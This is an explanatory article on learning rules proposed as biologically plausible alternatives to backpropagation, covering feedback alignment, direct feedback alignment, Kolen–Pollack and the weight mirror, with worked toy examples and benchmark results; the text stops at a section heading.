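# Biologically plausible learning rules proposed as alternatives to backpropagation

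## Backpropagation and the objections to it as a model of the brain

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes, for every weight in a neural network, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the network's error. Almost every neural network in use today learns with it, from image classifiers to large language models. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in its familiar form in 1986, and some neuroscientists immediately objected that no brain could run it. Researchers have since proposed many other learning rules, which are formulas for how each weight changes after an example. The main families are feedback alignment, target propagation, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation, the forward-forward algorithm and Hebbian rules. Each drops or replaces some operation that backpropagation needs and that nobody has observed neurons performing.

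Before 1986, the leading theory of learning in the brain was the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, Hebb's principle explained some limited kinds of learning but provided no targeted way for neurons deep inside a large network to correct the network's mistakes. Working out how much each connection contributed to an error is the credit assignment problem.

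### Layers, loss and gradient descent

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number, its activation. A unit multiplies every activation arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. Units correspond loosely to neurons, and weights to the strengths of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. With one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, the whole computation is:

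a = W1 x

h = φ(a)

y = W2 h

Here x is the input, a is the summed input to the hidden units, h is their activation, and y is the output. The matrices W1 and W2 are tables with one weight for each pair of connected units.

Training requires a single number, the loss L, that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared distance between the output y and the target t, L = ½‖y − t‖². The ½ is included so that the slope of the loss with respect to the output equals the output error, e = y − t.

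Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of L, one for each weight, and each weight moves a little way against its own slope:

W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The hard part is computing the slopes. Backpropagation computes all of them with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to see how the loss changed would also give the slopes, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for every example.

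### The backward pass

The last layer of weights is easy. Raising the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit changes that output in proportion to the hidden unit's activation, and the loss then changes in proportion to the output's error. So the slope for each weight is the error at its receiving end times the activation at its sending end:

∂L/∂W2 = e hᵀ

A weight in W1 affects the loss only indirectly, through a hidden unit and then through everything that unit feeds. The chain rule of calculus handles this by multiplying the slopes along the path. A hidden unit influences every output through its weights in W2, so the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight that connects the hidden unit to that output. In matrix form this sum is W2ᵀe, where ᵀ marks the transpose, the same table of weights with rows and columns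 swapped. Multiplying by φ′(a), the slope of the unit's own response, gives the hidden unit's error signal δ, and the slope for W1 follows the same pattern as before:

δ = (W2ᵀ e) ⊙ φ′(a)

∂L/∂W1 = δ xᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. Deeper networks repeat this step. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) gives a general derivation, in which each layer's δ is computed from the δ of the layer above, the transposed weights between the two layers, and the local slope. The sums and activations from the forward pass are stored until the backward pass has used them.

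The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output. In this example, x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, the target is 0, and φ leaves its argument unchanged, so its slope is 1. The forward pass gives h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the error e is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The backward pass gives a gradient of e × h = 0.5 for w2 and e × w2 × x = 2 for w1. As a check, raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the output to 1.02 and the loss to 0.5202, a rise of about 0.02, or twice the change in the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w1 to 0.3 and w2 to 1.95, which lowers the output to 0.585 and the loss to about 0.17.

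### What neurons would have to do

Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after sharing the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation" (quoted in Quanta Magazine). His objection rests on what information a synapse can use. The usual standard, which Scardecchia adopts, is that the change in a synapse should depend only on the activity of the two neurons it joins, plus at most a signal broadcast to the whole network by chemicals such as dopamine. A rule that uses only the activity of the two neurons is strictly local. In the toy network, the connection w1 has access to x and h, but its gradient also requires e and w2.

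The **weight transport** problem arises because the backward pass multiplies the error by w2 to get the update for w1, but w2 is the strength of a synapse onto another neuron. Stephen Grossberg objected in *Competitive Learning* (1987) that the forward weights would somehow have to travel to the feedback pathway. A neuron receives other neurons' outputs, but those outputs don't carry information about how strong their synapses are. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, notes that synapses mostly transmit in one direction. The error would therefore need its own return connections, with strengths that stay equal to the forward ones while both keep changing. Cortex contains more two-way connections than chance would produce, but Scardecchia points out that many pairs of neurons lack them, and that where they exist, the two directions do not match precisely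 in strength or even in sign.

**Separate phases.** Backpropagation runs the network forward, then stops and sends errors δ back through the layers without changing the activations h. Cortex operates continuously and without a common clock, so some outside controller would have to switch every neuron between the two phases at the right moment. Feedback in the brain also changes neural activity. In experiments on monkeys in the late 1990s, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found that when an animal attends to an object, the cortical neurons representing that object become more active.

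**Waiting before updating.** A related problem is that w1 cannot change until the error has come back, and the network has to preserve the state of the forward pass until then. Suppose a new input, x = 3, reaches the toy network before the old error reaches w1. The product e × w2 × x is then 6 instead of 2, because it combines the error from one example with the activity from another. The weights must also stay fixed. If w2 has already changed to 1.95 when the error passes through it, w1 receives 1.95 instead of 2. This difference is harmless here but can grow with larger steps and more layers.

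**Signed errors.** If the target in the toy network were 2 instead of 0, the error would be −1 and the gradient for w1 would be −2. Backpropagation needs negative numbers as well as positive ones, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. This seems to be one of the easier problems, since a rate below some resting level could represent a negative error, or separate groups of neurons could carry positive and negative errors. Either scheme needs extra mechanisms, which researchers would have to find in the brain.

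Backpropagation multiplies each error signal by the exact derivative φ′(a), the slope of the unit's response at the value a had during the forward pass. Real neurons mostly communicate in spikes, which are all-or-nothing pulses. An all-or-nothing response is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. This matters less when the derivative need not be precise. A rectified linear unit outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0, and the backward pass needs only a record of whether the unit was active.

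Another objection is that a supervised loss requires something to supply the right answer. Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that no teacher in the brain tells each neuron in the motor cortex to switch on or off. This objection applies more to the supervised loss than to backpropagation, which works equally well on a loss that the network computes from its own input, such as the error in predicting the next word.

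Real neurons generally either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them (Dale's principle), whereas a unit in an artificial network can do both. This difference need not be an obstacle, since Etter reports that networks constrained by Dale's principle can train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided the inhibitory units centre and standardise the excitatory signals.

### Could brains approximate it?

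The objections concern the specific operations in backpropagation, and a brain might approximate the gradient with other operations. Timothy Lillicrap, Adam Santoro, Luke Marris, Colin Akerman and Hinton argued this in *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020). They propose that feedback connections change neurons' activity, and that the difference between activity with and without feedback replaces backpropagation's error signal.

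Suppose an outside influence pushes the toy network's output slightly toward its target, from 1 to 0.9. If a feedback connection of strength 2 runs from the output to the hidden unit, the hidden activation drops by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3 (ignoring further reverberation). Multiplying this change by x gives −0.2, which is the size of the push times the gradient of 2, with the sign that lowers the loss. The synapse w1 can therefore learn from the activity on its two sides, with no separate channel for signed errors. However, the feedback connection must still have the same strength as w2, and the synapse must still compare activity at two moments.

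The paper's broader argument is that because following the gradient works very well in deep networks, natural selection "would favour getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Synced, 2020). On this view, the success of deep learning is evidence about the brain. That seems like a reason to keep looking for such a mechanism in the brain more than a reason to believe it exists, since selection can only favour mechanisms that cells can build, and the five researchers acknowledge that many pieces are missing.

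Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have two separate sets of dendrites (the branches that receive signals), one near the base of the cell and one at the top. In models by Konrad Kording in 2001, and later by Blake Richards and colleagues, the lower set handles the forward signal and the upper set handles the feedback, so the network can process both at once instead of switching between phases. Richards's team has trained simulated networks of such neurons on various tasks. There is still no direct evidence that living brains learn this way, but Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford have suggested how to look for it. Across 1,056 artificial networks, they could identify the learning rule from the activity of a subset of units over time. Recordings from monkeys might one day allow the same analysis.

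### Hinton's changing view

Hinton has taken several positions on whether the brain uses backpropagation and whether the algorithm is any good. In September 2017, Axios reported that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces his advice to "throw it all away and start again". In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he said that the reporting had lost the context. He explained that he had been talking about how to understand the brain, and that if the brain uses some other method, that method would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems. He said it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation.

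Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain. By 2023 he argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, though by his figures it had between 500 billion and a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion. In the interview covered by Fortune (2023), he suggested that GPT-4 perhaps has a "much better learning algorithm" than people do. In a later lecture reported by Analytics India Magazine, he said he had stopped believing that making networks more like brains would improve them.

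Hinton's 2023 argument is suggestive but loose, because it is based on knowledge per connection, and a model that has read far more text than any person could has had far more to store. People need many fewer examples to learn most things. Backpropagation may well be the better method when connections are scarce and data is plentiful, but it could be the worse one when the reverse is true. Hinton's wider case for digital systems also relies on identical copies of a model being able to share what each has learned, but that advantage comes from digital hardware and would hold under any learning rule.

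### Why look for another rule

If Hinton is right, the hope that imitating the brain will improve performance is a weak reason to look for biologically plausible learning rules. But neuroscientists want to know how the brain learns whether or not the answer is useful to engineers, and a rule that works in simulation and is consistent with known anatomy gives them something to test.

Engineers care about how much power deep learning uses. In *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this power use to repeated forward and backward passes and to the synchronised updating of very many parameters. They are interested in analogue devices, such as networks of resistors or oscillators, that compute by physically settling into a low-energy state. Local rules suit such devices because each component can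 adjust itself using quantities already present at that component.

Backpropagation also requires memory to store activations until the backward pass is done. A network of 100 layers with 1,000 units each stores 100,000 activations per example, or 100 million for a batch of 1,000 examples, which is about as many as the network has weights. A rule that could update each layer as soon as the signal had passed through it would need to store only one layer's activations at a time, or 1 million numbers for the same batch.

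### The standard tests

Claims that a rule can replace backpropagation are based mostly on a few shared benchmarks. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes. A network with no hidden layer classifies roughly nine in ten correctly, so a good MNIST score is weak evidence that a rule can assign credit through multiple layers. Hidden layers matter much more on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five highest-ranked choices. Random guessing on ImageNet would score 0.1% and 0.5% respectively. The usual measure for language models is perplexity,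 which expresses how uncertain the model is about each next word or word fragment. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing evenly among 20 options, and lower is better.

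## Fixed random feedback: feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment

The weight transport problem would disappear if the feedback connections did not have to match the forward weights. In small networks they do not have to, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. Connections with random strengths, set before training and never changed, carried the error back well enough for the hidden layers to learn. The method, feedback alignment, changes backpropagation in one place. The error signal for the hidden units becomes

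δ = (B e) ⊙ φ′(a)

where the feedback weights B, a fixed matrix of random numbers, take the place of W2ᵀ. Everything else stays the same, including the update for W2. A synapse in W1 now needs its own input, the slope of its own unit's response, and the one number in δ that belongs to that unit. It needs no information about W2. In a deeper network, the error signal still travels down one layer at a time, and each step multiplies it by a different random matrix.

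Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the step-by-step journey as well. In direct feedback alignment, every hidden layer l receives the output error through its own random matrix:

δ_l = (B_l e) ⊙ φ′(a_l)

All the layers can then update at once, as soon as the forward pass has produced an output. The rule is still not strictly local, because it relies on a detailed broadcast signal. Each neuron receives its own weighted sum of all the output errors (1,000 of them on ImageNet), whereas dopamine could deliver roughly the same signal to every neuron. The errors are also still signed, and the rule still uses the slope φ′.

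In early tests on MNIST, Lillicrap and colleagues measured an average test error of 2.1% for feedback alignment and 2.4% for backpropagation over 20 runs. When they randomly deleted half of the forward weights and half of the feedback weights, the error with feedback alignment was 2.4%. They also trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,500 noisy on-off units each, with the forward and feedback pathways running at the same time, and reached an error of 1.8%. Nøkland found that direct feedback alignment did almost as well as backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

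### Why random feedback works

The feedback only has to push the hidden units in a direction within 90° of the one backpropagation would use, so it doesn't have to equal W2ᵀ. Lillicrap and colleagues write this condition as eᵀ W2 B e > 0, on average over the training examples. In the toy network with one hidden unit, B is a single number b and the condition reduces to w2·b > 0, so b must have the same sign as w2. A random b has the wrong sign half the time, and w1 then moves the wrong way. The network can still learn because w2 also changes, and it tends to move toward the sign of b.

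To see why, suppose the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. The two weights then change at these rates:

dw1/dt = −b e x

dw2/dt = −e w1 x

Multiplying the first line by w1 and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, −b e w1 x. The left-hand sides are the rates of change of w1²/2 and of b·w2, so these two quantities always rise and fall together, and their difference never changes:

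w1²/2 − b·w2 = constant

If w1 grows in magnitude, b·w2 has to grow by the same amount, whatever the sign of w1. This pushes w2 toward having the same sign as b.

The toy network with x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2 outputs 1. If the target is 2, backpropagation raises w1, but feedback alignment with b = −1 lowers it. The output at first moves away from the target, falling from 1 to 0 and then to about −1.69. By then w1 is negative and still falling, so w2 is falling too, and it passes zero when w1 reaches about −2.06. After that, w2 and b have the same sign, and the updates to both weights reduce the error. The network settles at w1 ≈ −2.43 and w2 ≈ −0.82, whose product is 2.

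For a single training example, this always works in the linear toy network as long as b and x are not zero. The weight w1 stops changing only when the error is zero. It can't grow forever, because a large enough w1 gives w2 the same sign as b, and the update then reduces the error.

The same calculation applies to whole matrices when the hidden units are linear or rectified linear. Half the sum of the squared weights in W1, minus the overlap between W2 and Bᵀ (the sum of the products of their matching entries), stays constant during training. A network that starts with small weights must enlarge W1 to learn anything, so W2 has to turn toward Bᵀ. Lillicrap and colleagues describe how information about B accumulates in W1 and then passes into W2, whose update depends on the hidden activations. They tested this explanation by training only W1, then only W2, then only W1 again. The hidden layer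 learned effectively in the last stage, after W2 had turned. In their linear network, the angle between the two error signals began near 90° and shrank quickly but never reached zero.

The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Nøkland proved that updates of this kind contain a component that improves the alignment between neighbouring layers, but he had to assume that the update direction for each example stays constant, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error falls. One of his experiments resembles the toy example. He froze a random first hidden layer and trained the layers above it by backpropagation, which brought the training error to about 5%. He then let the first layer learn by direct feedback alignment. The error rose at first and then fell to zero in about 50 passes through the data.

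### Align, then memorise

If W2 has to line up with a random matrix, it's not obvious how it can also take the values that solve the task. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (*Align, then memorise*, 2020) studied this in networks with one hidden layer, where the two feedback methods are identical. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights labelled random inputs, and a "student" network learned to reproduce the labels. They derived equations for the student's test error throughout training, and the equations' predictions closely matched simulations.

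Learning had two phases. In the first, W2 grew in the direction of the feedback weights until it was perfectly aligned with them and the hidden layer received the same updates as under backpropagation. The error then plateaued, because a W2 perfectly aligned with random weights cannot fit the teacher. In the second phase, fitting the data made W2 somewhat less aligned with the feedback weights.

It could do this without losing the useful feedback because a network usually has many equally good solutions. The sigmoid units in these experiments respond to −a with the negative of their response to a, so reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. The student always ended at the equivalent solution closest to the feedback weights.

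Rectified linear units don't allow this sign reversal. If the hidden unit in the toy network above is rectified, the wrong-signed feedback lowers w1 to zero, where the unit's activity and slope are both zero, so the output stays at 0 although the target is 2. Refinetti and colleagues found that a rectified student can copy its teacher only if enough of the random feedback weights happen to have the right signs. For a teacher with two hidden units and positive output weights, at least two feedback weights must be positive. A student with two hidden units meets that condition a quarter of the time, one with three units half the time, and one with eight units about 96% of the time. In the experiments, too, almost every student with four times as many hidden units as its teacher learned perfectly. Spare units therefore help by making it more likely that enough feedback weights have the right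 signs, and practical networks have plenty of spare units.

The same preference appeared in networks with four layers of weights trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Refinetti and colleagues trained two networks by backpropagation from different starting weights, the final weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine of at most 0.01. Two networks trained by direct feedback alignment with the same feedback matrices reached cosines between 0.5 and 1. The random matrices therefore largely determine which solution the network finds. The lower layers also reached peak alignment and started to fit the data before the higher ones.

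### Why convolutional layers are hard to align

Most image classifiers of the 2010s used convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position in the image. The full weight matrix of such a layer is mostly zeros, with the same few filter values repeated in the remaining entries. According to Refinetti and colleagues, alignment requires this matrix to become proportional to a product of two feedback matrices. The feedback matrices are random and lack this structure, so no choice of filter can meet the requirement.

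A fully connected layer from 100 units to 100 units has 10,000 weights that can change independently to align with the feedback, while a one-dimensional convolutional layer of the same size with a filter three units wide has three. With the best possible filter, the convolutional layer's weight matrix would typically have a cosine of about √(3/10,000), or 0.017, with a random 100 by 100 feedback matrix.

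This explains poor alignment better than poor accuracy. Refinetti and colleagues point out that direct feedback alignment could still find a good route that differs from backpropagation's, and that high alignment at the end of training doesn't guarantee a good result. Small convolutional networks do in fact learn moderately well with direct feedback alignment.

### Tests on large tasks, 2018 to 2022

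In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested plain feedback alignment on ImageNet, where it performed far worse than backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) still lists these tests as the largest for the method. Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) replied in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* that image classification shouldn't be the only test. They tried direct feedback alignment on eleven architectures in four other areas.

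Direct feedback alignment trained all of them, with mixed results. One test used 46 million records of whether people clicked on an advertisement, and scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. For an architecture called DeepFM, direct feedback alignment scored 0.7956 and backpropagation 0.7954. However, a shallow model without deep layers already scored 0.7915, so there was very little to gain from good credit assignment. In Deep & Cross, backpropagation reached 0.8104 and direct feedback alignment 0.8009, only about half of the benefit of depth. Networks that classify papers in a citation graph showed a similar pattern. On the Cora dataset, a two-layer network reached 79.9% accuracy with direct feedback alignment and 80.1% with backpropagation, but on PubMed a network with five attention layers reached 79.9% and 87.2%. In a system that renders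 new views of a three-dimensional scene, direct feedback alignment produced recognisable but less sharp images, with about 3.6 times the squared error per pixel (a difference of 5.6 decibels).

The test most relevant to present-day AI used a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer is a stack of identical blocks, each containing an attention layer and a few ordinary layers. Launay and colleagues trained one with six blocks on text from Wikipedia. Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 29.8. Direct feedback alignment reached 52.0 when the random feedback went to each block and backpropagation ran inside it, and 93.3 when the feedback went to each layer within the blocks. Even the second version used transposed weights in a few places. A baseline with untrained deep layers had a perplexity above 400, so the deep layers had learned something. Tuning the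 optimiser had lowered the block-level figure from 95.0 to 52.0, and the team hoped that more tuning would close the remaining gap with backpropagation.

Two years later, Launay helped test that hope in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022). The paper started from the hypothesis that direct feedback alignment would give better language models for the same amount of computing. The researchers trained transformers of 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English web text. They chose the optimiser settings separately for each method and, in a third set of models, trained only the top layer.

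They set up the test to favor direct feedback alignment as much as they could. They used backpropagation inside each block and left that computation out of the comparison. They sent back the error from just before the final layer, where it has at most 1,408 values instead of 51,200. They also removed the shortcut connections from the backward path and used a smoother slope there than the forward pass implied, because both changes improved learning.

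By their accounting, a training run costs about 6ND operations with backpropagation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and 4ND with direct feedback alignment, which skips the backward pass. The question was whether that saving of a third made up for slower learning. To answer it, they fitted a power law to the best loss that each method reached at each computing budget C:

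loss ∝ C^α

The fitted exponents α were −0.071 for backpropagation, −0.040 for direct feedback alignment and −0.019 for training the top layer alone. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 15%, 9% and 4% respectively. Direct feedback alignment would need about 60 times as much compute to get the improvement that backpropagation gets from ten times as much.

Filipovich and colleagues concluded that backpropagation was better at every compute budget, and would be even if special hardware made the backward pass and weight updates require no compute. The models span only a ninefold range of sizes, so the exponents are unreliable for predicting the performance of much larger ones. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on extrapolation, because direct feedback alignment was already behind among the smallest models and fell further behind as the models grew. The study covers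 one rule and one architecture, and it measures only computing efficiency, not whether a brain could learn this way.

### Feedback that follows the network

Much of the later work no longer keeps the feedback fixed. The correct feedback matrix for a layer is the transpose of its Jacobian, which records how much each output would change with each of the layer's activations. In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) estimate the Jacobian without a backward pass. Their method, GrAPE, computes how the outputs would respond to a small random change in a layer's activations. Multiplying each output's response by each element of the random change gives a very noisy estimate of the Jacobian that is correct on average. GrAPE moves the feedback matrix a little toward this estimate, then updates the weights as direct feedback alignment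 would. It also occasionally takes one backpropagation step on a small batch to stop errors from building up in deep networks.

The title's guarantee is only that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true Jacobian is positive, with a lower bound that shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a layer of 1,000 units, the bound is at most 0.025 for a single estimate. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the feedback matrix that GrAPE learns from the estimate, so that matrix could still point the wrong way. Caillon and colleagues set biological plausibility aside because they are interested in updating layers in parallel, and their transformers still use backpropagation inside the attention blocks.

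In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single feedback matrix, even a well-trained one, can be right for every input, because each input switches on different units and so changes the Jacobian of a nonlinear network. They attach a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and train it to predict the correct label from that layer's activations. The small network's Jacobian at the current activations then serves as the feedback matrix for the main network's output error. Computing this Jacobian requires the small network's transposed weights, so the method brings back weight transport on a smaller scale.

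The two papers used different training set-ups, so the CIFAR-10 accuracies below are comparable only within a row.

| Network | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow convolutional network (Caillon and colleagues) | 74.66% | 69.34% | 73.1% |
| Four-layer convolutional network (Lin and colleagues) | 81.36% | 71.59% | 78.62% |
| AlexNet (Lin and colleagues) | 90.95% | 80.68% | 87.38% |
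| ResNet-32, layer-by-layer feedback (Lin and colleagues) | 92.23% | 60.62% | 81.53% |

Both methods recover more than half of the accuracy that fixed feedback loses. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the remaining gap to backpropagation widens with depth, from under 3 percentage points in the smallest network to almost 11 in ResNet-32. The gap is also larger on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of the same kind of photograph, ResNet-32 scored 67.98% with backpropagation, 50.45% with nonlinear feedback and 15.24% with fixed random feedback.

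### Error diffusion and Dale's principle

None of these methods respects Dale's principle, since a unit's outgoing weights can have mixed signs. In *Diffusing Blame*, a Sakana AI paper, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) test a rule that does, called error diffusion. Each layer has one group of excitatory units and one of inhibitory units. Units excite their own group in the next layer and inhibit the other group, and no weight can become negative. The rule also has no random feedback matrix. Each hidden unit receives the error of one output, assigned in rotation, so with ten classes every tenth unit gets the error for the same class.

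Such crude feedback can work because the architecture fixes the signs. Raising an excitatory unit's activity can only raise the excitatory outputs, no matter how many layers separate them, so with a single output the sign of the error always gives the direction in which the unit's activity should change. In the toy network, this would amount to guaranteeing that w2 and b are both positive. With ten outputs, the direction is no longer guaranteed to be right, because a unit assigned to one class also excites the outputs for the other nine.

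Yamada and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for direct feedback alignment without the sign constraint. Their network needs about four times as many parameters as an unconstrained one of the same width. Much of the performance depends on adjustments that matter on one task but hardly at all on the other. For example, subtracting the average error for each class within a batch raised accuracy by 47.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

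They also tried the rule in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labels. They replaced backpropagation with error diffusion in PPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, error diffusion earned an average reward of 5,494, against 5,581 for direct feedback alignment and 3,520 for backpropagation. The advantage of the two alternatives is uncertain, because error diffusion without the sign constraint earned only 3,498 and each figure is an average of just five runs. On Craftax, a more complex exploration game, backpropagation scored highest at 27.0, followed by error diffusion at 20.9 and direct feedback alignment at 19.8. Accurate credit assignment seems to matter less for controlling a simple simulated body than for a long and varied task.

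### When accuracy and gradient cosine mislead

Papers on random feedback usually use test accuracy and gradient cosine as evidence for their claims. Gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between the rule's error signal and backpropagation's. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) show in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* that both can look acceptable when the deep layers have learned nothing useful. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, in which each block adds its output to a running total. In one comparison network, the blocks stayed frozen at their random starting values, so only the layers before and after them could learn.

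In a network with two blocks, backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, and the network with frozen blocks reached 34.9%. Feedback alignment reached 34.5% with an average cosine of 0.48, and direct feedback alignment reached 29.7% with a cosine of 0.19. Training the blocks with feedback alignment therefore gave no improvement over leaving them frozen, and training them with direct feedback alignment lowered accuracy.

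The cosine didn't show this partly because it was averaged over blocks. In a network with four blocks, feedback alignment's average of 0.23 came almost entirely from the deepest block, where the cosine was 0.95, while the shallowest block was near zero. Direct feedback alignment had the opposite pattern, with 0.39 in the shallowest block and about zero in the deepest.

The cosine measurement can also become invalid. The training rule in these experiments rewards blocks for producing ever larger outputs, and under direct feedback alignment the size of the running total grew from about 100 to about 100 million. A final normalisation step scales that total back down, which shrinks backpropagation's gradient by the same factor. The gradient's length fell below 10⁻⁸, where the standard software stops dividing by the vector's true length, so the reported cosine no longer measured direction. Penalising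 large block outputs reduced this problem, but ranking the methods by cosine still gave a different order from three tests of whether the blocks were useful.

Hao and colleagues recommend reporting the cosine for each layer and checking that activations stay at a reasonable scale, that the reference gradient is large enough to measure, and that trained blocks beat frozen ones. Their experiments don't show that earlier successes were illusory, because they use small residual networks and a local loss that doesn't limit the size of a block's output. The 2020 and 2022 language-model experiments each included a baseline with untrained deep layers, and direct feedback alignment clearly beat it both times.

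## Learned feedback weights and learned targets

Fixed random feedback works only if the forward weights can align with it, and on ImageNet they do not align closely enough. An alternative is to train the feedback weights B as well, so that they approach W2ᵀ. In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published a way to do this without weight transport.

### The Kolen–Pollack rule

Two synapses can become equal without exchanging their strengths, as long as they always change by the same amount and both decay. Take one forward weight W and its matching feedback weight B. At every step, both receive the same adjustment A and both lose a small fraction λ of their current value:

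W ← W + A − λW

B ← B + A − λB

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels A, whatever it is:

W − B ← (1 − λ)(W − B)

After t steps, the difference is therefore (1 − λ)ᵗ times its initial size. Decay gradually erases the weights' different initial values, while learning changes both weights by the same amount. In the toy network with w2 = 2 and b = −1, the difference starts at 3. With λ = 0.01, it falls to about 1.1 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 500.

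This seems to replace the transport of weights with the transport of weight changes, which is no easier for a brain. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, got around this by having each synapse compute the shared change for itself. The update for W2 is the output error e times the hidden activation h. A feedback synapse already receives e as its input, so if the forward pathway also sends h to the neuron it feeds, it can form the same product:

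W2 ← W2 − η e hᵀ − λW2

B ← B − η h eᵀ − λB

The second update is the transpose of the first, so B approaches W2ᵀ. In deeper networks, the error signal δ of the layer above replaces e.

The wiring the rule needs makes it somewhat less plausible. If separate neurons carry activations and errors, each forward neuron needs its own partner in the feedback pathway. Akrout and colleagues point out that such precise wiring exists in some places, such as the cerebellum, where each Purkinje cell connects with exactly one climbing fibre. If the same neurons carry both activations and errors, they have to keep the two signals separate.

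The two pathways also need matching decay rates, but matching learning rates matter less. If every feedback synapse learned twice as fast, then by the same subtraction B would approach 2W2ᵀ, which has the same direction as W2ᵀ. Strong decay aligns the weights quickly but can interfere with learning, so the choice of λ is a compromise, and Akrout and colleagues had no proof that a good balance always exists.

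### The weight mirror

Their other method, the weight mirror, estimates the forward weights from noise. Suppose the hidden unit in the toy network ignores its input and randomly takes an activation of 1 or −1. The output is then 2 or −2, so the product of the two activations is always 2, the value of w2.

In a larger network, many hidden units affect each output at once. If they fire independently, with a mean of zero and variance σ², the contributions of the other units average out, and the average of h yᵀ is σ²W2ᵀ. The feedback weights can therefore learn with a simple Hebbian rule, plus decay to stop them from growing forever:

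B ← B + η h yᵀ − λB

During mirroring, the forward neurons must drive the feedback neurons, so that the feedback neurons carry h and y instead of errors. The network must therefore alternate between learning from data and mirroring, which brings back the separate phases that critics of backpropagation object to. Neighbouring layers also have to take turns, because the activity a noisy layer passes on is no longer independent across units. Akrout and colleagues suggest that mirroring might happen during sleep or even before birth, since it needs no sensory input. If the feedback weights match the forward weights poorly, more mirroring can improve the match.

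### Tests on ImageNet

Akrout and colleagues tested both methods on residual networks with 18 and 50 layers. Their top-1 error rates on ImageNet were:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| Kolen–Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Sign symmetry | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4% | 98.9% |

The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the first three methods are hard to tell apart. The weight mirror kept its error signals within 25° of backpropagation's in every layer of ResNet-50, and Kolen–Pollack brought the angle close to zero within 20 passes through the data. With feedback alignment, the angle stayed above 80° in most layers. The networks in these tests still used a little weight transport, because they sent one scaling number per feedback neuron from the forward path to the feedback path.

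These results were much better than those from fixed feedback, but they depended on tuning. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) confirmed that Kolen–Pollack matched backpropagation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the earlier paper's settings. It did worse than backpropagation on the ResNet-50v2 variant and on versions with 101 and 152 layers. The best settings varied greatly between architectures, so an advantage on one network is weak evidence of an advantage on another.

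### Matching only the signs

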